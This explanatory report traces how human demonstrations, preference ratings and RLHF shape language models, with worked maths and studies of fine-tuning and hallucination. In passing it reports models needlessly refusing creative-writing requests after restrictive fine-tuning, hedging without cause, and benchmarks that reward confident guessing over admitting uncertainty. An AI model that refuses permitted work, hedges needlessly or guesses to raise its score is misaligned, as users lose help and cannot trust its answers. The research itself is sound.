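# Human feedback as a way of passing human knowledge to language models: fine-tuning, preference ratings and RLHF

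## What is human feedback in the training of a language model?

Human feedback is information that people provide specifically to train a language model. It includes answers they write, choices they make between answers and, increasingly, written criteria that a good answer has to meet. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text, to turn a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

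### Why a base model does not simply answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

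$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. If the opening tokens are a prompt $x$, the same calculation gives a probability for every possible answer $y$. Researchers call the model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$.

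Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3) to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as a request for an answer, so the base model continues a question as it would any other text, in the way similar text tends to continue.

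According to Fortune (2022), when a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it tended to produce more phrases like the request. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely and competently doing the task a user has in mind.

Such a model may still be able to do the task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list was for in a short piece of code. It answered about half of the time, but in the sample they printed, it continued the question with four multiple-choice options. Users also learned to write a request as a document whose natural continuation was the answer. For example, they could open with several solved cases, which researchers call a few-shot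 prompt.

### What people put in

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and announced in January 2022. It became the template for later training with human feedback. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Papers usually call such people labelers or annotators; this report uses "rater" for anyone who writes, compares or scores answers for training. Candidates took a screening test that measured how closely they agreed with the researchers on which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts.

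OpenAI first had to collect prompts, which was difficult because people seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3. It asked raters to write arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what customers had said they wanted the model for. OpenAI used these prompts to train an early InstructGPT, which it released in beta in early 2021. Customers who tried that model on a test page then supplied prompts of the kind OpenAI needed. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, while only 12% were open questions.

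On top of the prompts, raters supplied demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate, and preference ratings, which are judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. The training sets looked like this:

| Used for | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | Total | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
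| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The figure of 12,725 in the first row slightly overstates how much the raters wrote. When a rater wrote one instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI made several training items from it by shuffling the examples.

### One prompt through the three steps

One rater wrote a prompt that defined "serendipity" as events turning out happily by chance and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 continued the text as if it were a worksheet. It gave three more definitions, all wrong, and after each it repeated the instruction to use the word in a sentence.

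In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a rater writes the answer. In this example, it was a single sentence about running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom. Training then works much as in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict the rater's text, so the tokens of that sentence become more probable after that prompt. One example changes little, but training on thousands of them, on varied tasks, produces a model that tends to respond to a request by fulfilling it.

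In the second step, OpenAI sampled four to nine answers to each prompt from its models, and a rater ranked them, with ties allowed. Ouyang and colleagues did not print a ranking for the serendipity prompt, but a rater would presumably have placed a correct sentence above another page of exercises. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network of 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. A formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one.

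The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts as the SFT model, generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the policy towards answers that score well. No person reads these answers. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds, about eight for each prompt. A penalty based on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) kept the policy close to its starting point, known as the reference model.

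This last step used only customers' prompts, so it could not have included the serendipity exercise. The finished model still answered the exercise. It restated the definition, then described a woman called Lori who moved to a city and stumbled on the right job in marketing. Its answer was 55 words long, compared with the rater's 14.

### What OpenAI found

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take three points. When GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt to help it, the figure fell to 71%. The second number is the fairer one, I would guess most readers will feel, 

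because part of GPT-3's handicap lay in the form of the request. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its predecessor, but the preference held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Invented content became rarer after training on human feedback. On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only what the prompt provides, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Examples were still easy to find. When a rater asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini, GPT-3 continued the recipe. InstructGPT produced a list, but it included eight zucchini and a pound of beef, and the recipe gave neither quantity.

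Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of forty people by hiring a separate group of raters who had supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters left out of it 69.6% of the time. These results are decent evidence against overfitting to the original raters, but weak evidence of what people in general prefer, because the new raters came from the same two suppliers and did the same paid job.

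Other results were mixed. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it sometimes accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. All these figures are for models from 2022. Developers still use the sequence of demonstrations, ratings and reinforcement learning, but they have made many changes to each part and to who supplies the data.

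### Where the method came from

Researchers had been training simple agents on human ratings since at least 2011, years before OpenAI used the method for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers used 900 of these choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to score with a hand-written rule. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and added the KL penalty to keep its text coherent. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 picks were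 enough to train the model to write in a requested style. People then preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

### A channel from person to model

A rater records a judgement as a label, which may be a written answer or a ranking. A training procedure then uses the labels to change the model's behaviour. Only the labels pass from the rater to the model, so anything the rater thought but did not record is lost unless it can be inferred from many other labels.

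One of InstructGPT's faults illustrates how raters' preferences can shape a model's behaviour. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or honest admissions of uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, an instruction to reward honest doubt led the model to hedge even where there was little doubt, since rankings record which answers raters preferred but not why.

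Human knowledge can be lost at every step. The rater was not the user and had to infer from the prompt alone what the user wanted. Two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. OpenAI discarded ties when it trained the reward model, so judgements that two answers were equally good had no effect on it. Researchers also shaped the judgements by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and customers' prompts determined which subjects came up.

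### Facts, skills and standards

How well human feedback works depends on what a person is trying to teach the model. This might be a fact, such as what the vagus nerve does; a skill, such as translating or summarising; or a standard for what makes one answer better than another.

A rater who writes a demonstration can put a fact directly into the answer. One rater, explaining the lump people feel under stress, described the vagus nerve. Raters who give preference ratings can only favour an answer that already contains the fact, and only if they can tell that the fact is right.

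Evidence from InstructGPT suggests that a model's skills come mainly from pretraining rather than from the raters. At least 96% of InstructGPT's training data for this stage was in English, yet the model could write a story in French when the instruction was in French, so its French must have come overwhelmingly from pretraining. The raters seem to have taught the model to do what an instruction asks, but this carried over imperfectly to other languages. Given a similar request in Swedish, the model wrote a story mostly in English.

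Preference ratings are well suited to conveying standards for judging answers. OpenAI asked raters to weigh whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and chose which of these should come first. It told raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Text from the web contains examples of all these priorities but doesn't establish which one a model should follow.

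A learner can also acquire a skill that nobody demonstrated, given a standard and enough practice. The people who trained the backflipping robot could not have steered its joints through the movement, but they could recognise a better attempt. The robot used their judgements to learn the backflip by trial and error.

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it described the training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. This argument is somewhat persuasive for facts and skills, which take a great deal of text to learn, but much less so for standards for how to answer. Training a model to choose among ways of answering that it can already produce may take very little data and still change nearly every answer it gives.

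## What does a model learn from answers that people write for it?

A written answer reaches the model as a string of tokens, and supervised fine-tuning has one aim, which is to make that string more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a rater's answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the training procedure lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

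$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each term is zero when the model gives the rater's next token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Pretraining uses the same formula, but in fine-tuning developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose a rater answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". The question comes from an experiment described below, but the probabilities in this example are invented. The example allows only four possible first tokens, to keep the arithmetic short. One is "I", the start of "I don't know".

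The model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ and converts the scores into probabilities with $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_w e^{z_w}$. Differentiating the loss gives the rule for a training step, where $a$ is the rater's token and $\eta$ is the step size:

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v+\eta\,(\mathbf{1}[v=a]-p_v)$$

The rater's token gains $1-p_a$, and every other token loses in proportion to the probability it had. With $\eta=1$, one step does this:

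| Opening token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (don't know) | 40% | −0.40 | 35.7% |
| Louisiana | 35% | −0.35 | 32.9% |
| Texas | 23% | −0.23 | 24.3% |
| Hubbard | 2% | +0.98 | 7.1% |

The loss on this token falls from 3.91 to 2.65. Real training changes the parameters that produce the scores, in much smaller steps and for many examples at once, but it moves the scores in the same direction.

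"I don't know" lost more probability than any other reply, and Texas, which is wrong, became slightly more likely. That result depends on the starting probabilities, since the rule takes most from the most probable rival. But an honest admission of ignorance is always a rival if the rater wrote something else. If the model had already given the right token a probability of 95%, the push would have been 0.05 instead of 0.98, so the answers least familiar to the model change it most.

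The formula has no term for what the model knows or for whether the answer is true. It treats an answer the same way whether the rater grew up near Benedict, looked up the answer, or wrongly wrote "Texas". Hubbard County is in Minnesota, so "Minnesota" would also have been a fair answer, but the loss treats it as wrong.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that models learn to make things up when people write answers for them without knowing which facts the models contain. According to The Decoder, he described the base model's facts as a graph of linked items, and fine-tuning as learning a small function that reads from the graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as "Sci-Fi" and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to look up the answer and report it. If another demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo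 as "Solo" and the graph lacks that title, a lookup can't produce the answer, so this correct demonstration teaches the model to state something that sounds like a title. A wrong answer to a question the model could have answered correctly can teach it to leave out facts it has.

Raters can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what is in the model. Having a stronger model write the answers doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on a larger one's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

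He argued that training a model on facts it doesn't know will make it say more false things, because it picks up a habit of answering without knowledge. Researchers have since tested both the prediction and the explanation, with different results.

### What happens when the model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first closely controlled test of a conjecture that they trace back to at least 2021. They took a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and a large set of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions:

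| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
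| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of Unknown questions. They tested it on questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts slowly, even though unfamiliar answers produce larger training updates. A likely reason is that known examples all train the model to give the answer it already has, while it must store each new fact separately. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that peak, removing the unknown examples from the training set hardly changed accuracy.

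The damage came with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues ran 50 passes, enough for the model to reproduce every training answer. When they trained only on Unknown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. When they trained only on HighlyKnown ones, it barely moved, from 98.7% to 98.4%. Across all their mixtures, a straight line described test accuracy well:

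$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning a known fact helps about as much as learning an unknown one hurts. The choice of known facts also matters. Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best overall accuracy, because it made the model better at producing facts it could previously recall only some of the time.

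Errors also rose on kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, training on the locations of places could make answers about who founded a company less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without grounds as a general behaviour, as Schulman had said. However, they used a single model and answers a few words long, and most demonstrations are much longer.

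### More accurate answers, less accurate models

Lin, Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in longer text in *FLAME* (2024). They had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents to consult. They scored the biographies with FActScore, the percentage of an answer's factual claims that a reference source supports. Retrieval raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.1 to 55.4. But when they fine-tuned the model on the biographies written with retrieval, it scored 35.7 writing from memory, compared with 37.9 when they fine-tuned it on the biographies it had written from memory.

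The researchers saw a larger fall than this small two-point gap when they fine-tuned a model on answers that people had written. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset. Its FActScore on biographies dropped to 44.7, from 53.1 for the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt. The human answers had taught the model to say more, and the average biography gained about six correct facts and thirteen false ones.

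In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues addressed this loss of accuracy by replacing human answers with answers sampled from the base model when an instruction called for facts, and keeping human answers for everything else. This raised the score to 49.5 without making the model worse at following instructions. They then trained on preferences, scoring factual accuracy separately from helpfulness, and the resulting model scored 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure. No version beat the base model given worked examples, so the method recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

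### Guessing or forgetting?

Schulman's prediction had held up by then. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues then tested his explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They repeated the earlier experiment on open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with 8,000 facts the model knew well and 8,000 it did not know. Accuracy on other facts the model knew well rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

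If a habit of guessing caused the fall, any unknown fact should do about as much harm as any other. If the model were running out of room, the harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever they were about. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that new facts disturb old ones stored in a similar form. To test these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes like Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but by at most four after it learned a million codes.

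They also made names that were part real and part code. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The losses were larger when the base model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities.

The update rule from the Benedict example helps to explain why. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject, its key $k$, to a direction $u$ for each possible answer. One step of training on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

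$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\bar u$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the answer directions have length one and lie at right angles, the first factor is exactly the $\mathbf{1}[y=a]-p_y$ of the earlier rule. The second factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. If Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.5, half of the push towards Greece also lands on Milan, and if they overlap by 0.02, only a fiftieth does. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once enough of these pushes lift another country above it. The account is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts suffer more, not by how much.

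To reduce this forgetting, the researchers used a method called self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then taught the original model the new facts with a penalty on the KL divergence between its predictions and the copy's. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost all of the new ones. In a separate test on invented place names, a penalty on changes to the parameters themselves did not prevent most of the forgetting. Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard SFT and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

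These results are strong evidence against guessing as the cause of the forgetting. Both kinds of invented place gave the model the same practice at stating things it had no basis for, but only one kind caused much forgetting. Overlap might also explain some of the spill-over to unrelated questions that Gekhman and colleagues had attributed to a general habit.

However, the experiment could not have detected this habit. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. Schulman was concerned with questions that the model had never been able to answer, where it either invents something or admits that it doesn't know. A model could keep every old fact and still make up a stranger's birthday. The evidence on such questions favours Schulman. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*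 (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training data gave to unfamiliar examples, so they answer confidently if those answers were confident.

### Keeping the answers within the model's knowledge

If Schulman is right about unfamiliar questions, a model should be more willing to decline them once the facts it doesn't know are removed from its demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model to split each human answer into claims and write five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get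 a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims remained after rewriting.

Becker and colleagues also built three training sets that had the same prompts and 302 refusals and differed only in which claims the remaining 1,777 answers kept. They tested the resulting models on biographies of 500 people and on descriptions of 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark.

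| Known share of knowledge claims in training | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | WildHalu prompts refused | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often when asked about unfamiliar people. This result is close to what Schulman's argument predicts and is the best evidence for his explanation so far. The model trained on an even mix of known and unknown claims did about as badly as the one trained on no known claims. The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only one base model and one dataset, and answers in the all-known set contained more claims on average than those in the all-unknown set (16.5 against 12.6).

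Schulman seems to have been right about what happens when a model doesn't know the answer, but his explanation of why it starts to miss questions it used to get right seems wrong or at least incomplete. Those misses come mostly from interference, which a developer can reduce without changing the demonstrations.

The drawback of restricting the demonstrations is that the model refuses more requests. Compared with standard SFT, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by half because the model refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious policy, not better recall. Almost all the refused biographies were of people about whom the standard model had invented things. The model also needlessly refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following,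 most of them requests for creative writing.

*FLAME*'s approach did no better than standard SFT in this comparison. A model's own answers contain its mistakes, and a 4-billion-parameter model presumably makes more of them than the 70-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used. When Becker and colleagues checked the self-written answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims, the share of supported claims in biographies rose to 42.3%.

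### Why ignorance is hard to demonstrate

Raters have trouble knowing when to write "I don't know", because the right choice depends on which facts the model already has. It was a good answer to the Benedict question for training the PaLM 2 model that Gekhman and colleagues studied, which lacked the fact. The same demonstration would teach a model that has the fact to withhold it, so a dataset of honest refusals may go out of date as soon as the developer trains a better base model.

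A model can learn to decline questions it can't answer if someone first measures what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the questions were Unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original answers replied to every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled set replied to 58.7% and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also held steady over 50 passes through the training data, while the ordinary model's fell to 38.8%. Per 100 questions at the early stopping point, relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22, but also reduced right answers from 43 to about 36. Sorting the questions took more than 15 million model runs and required each question to have a single short answer that a program could check.

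Schulman concluded that imitation can teach a model the phrases people use to express doubt but not when to use them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it when. Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, the scorer needs to know whether an answer is right but not what information the model contains. If a wrong answer scores lower than declining to answer, a model gets a higher score by declining questions it tends to get wrong, so training makes it more likely to decline them.

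Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$1\cdot p-3\,(1-p)=4p-3$$

points for giving it. That is above zero only if $p$ is above 0.75. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.2 points on average. At 60% it loses 0.6, and the model does better to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule: to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (They print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

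For this to work, the model must have some internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought models have one, at least for simple questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint results from GPT-4 that support him. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, so a poorly chosen reward can damage the signal that a better reward would rely on.

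### Scores that reward a guess

With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score for answering is $p$, the probability of being right. This is never below the zero given for declining, so a model has no reason to decline, however low its confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks mark models this way. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Under such marking, a model that never guesses when unsure ranks below an otherwise identical one that always does, and developers who tune their models to rank higher will tend to preserve the guessing. The model that Gekhman and colleagues taught to say "I don't know" would score 36 points, against 43 for the same model without that training. If each wrong answer lost a point, the scores would be 14 and −14.

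Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't show how much of any model's hallucination comes from benchmarks. They also argue that guessing starts in pretraining, before people write any demonstrations, because the pretraining loss already favours plausible completions. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Demonstrations can make this guessing worse.

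They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination is easy to ignore. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses SimpleQA to give an example of what accuracy alone does not show. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, and its markers count "not attempted" separately from wrong, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains.

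| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at +1, −3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer one, but it was also wrong almost three times as often. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, still far below a 75% threshold. With scoring based on that threshold, a model that declined every question would have outscored both. The two models differ in many ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding restraint.

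All of these schemes need someone or something to establish that an answer is wrong. That is feasible when the answer is a birthday, but much harder when it is a page of advice with one misleading sentence. Schulman pointed out that the raters who compare answers for RLHF may lack the information to check a claim, and that a ranking shows which of two answers a rater prefers, but not by how much.

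## How do preference ratings become behaviour?

One rater's choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the winner is, but the split among many raters does. If 73 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, A is probably somewhat better, and if 99 do, almost anyone can tell the difference. Developers convert these splits into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

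### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Conversely, a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1 (all logarithms here are natural).

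A reward model has to produce such scores for answers that nobody has rated. OpenAI made InstructGPT's reward model from an SFT model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$L_R(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Each step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. If the scores start equal, that factor is 0.5. If the winner already leads by 3, it is only 0.05. When 73 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the opposing pushes balance once the model gives A a 73% chance, so the gap settles near 1.

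InstructGPT's reward model had to learn such splits indirectly, because most comparisons had a single rater. It needed many similar pairs from other prompts to learn that raters prefer one kind of answer 73% of the time. The pairs from a single ranking also overlap, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting.

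### From scores to a policy

A policy trained only to maximise the score would end up giving the single highest-scoring answer every time. RLHF therefore sets the expected score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

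To calculate the KL divergence, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. The result is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the original model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

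This objective has an exact solution, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reach by rewriting it. Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes them do so:

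$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.5\times1$, $0.3\times2.72$ and $0.2\times7.39$, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each weight by that total gives the second row below.

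| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

At $\beta=1$, a model that always gives the best answer scores lower on the training objective than the original model. The optimal model still gives A, the answer that raters like least, almost a fifth of the time. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty for moving away from the original model and cuts that share to 4%.

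The solution multiplies the probabilities that the reference model assigns. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very unlikely one needs a very large reward to become likely. If one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and its rival has 0.5, they become equally likely only when the first answer's score is higher by $\beta\log 500{,}000$, or about $13\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters would choose the rival about once in 500,000 comparisons, which no developer could establish from ratings. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 1.3 is enough, which corresponds to a 79% preference. A small $\beta$ therefore lets ordinary preferences change the model substantially, but it also increases the effect of the reward model's mistakes.

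Any particular page of text is extremely improbable, so in practice the total probability of a kind of answer matters, such as all answers that begin by asking the user a question. Ratings can make a rare kind of answer common, but they work poorly for producing a kind that the model almost never gives.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token answers. Developers instead move the policy towards the optimum by trial and error, usually with PPO.

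InstructGPT's training combined the reward model's score for each answer with a KL penalty on each token. A value model, which is a separate network, estimates the likely final reward from each partial answer. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer turns out better than that estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. PPO also limits how much a round of updates can gain from changing a token's probability, which keeps one unusually good result from changing the model too much.

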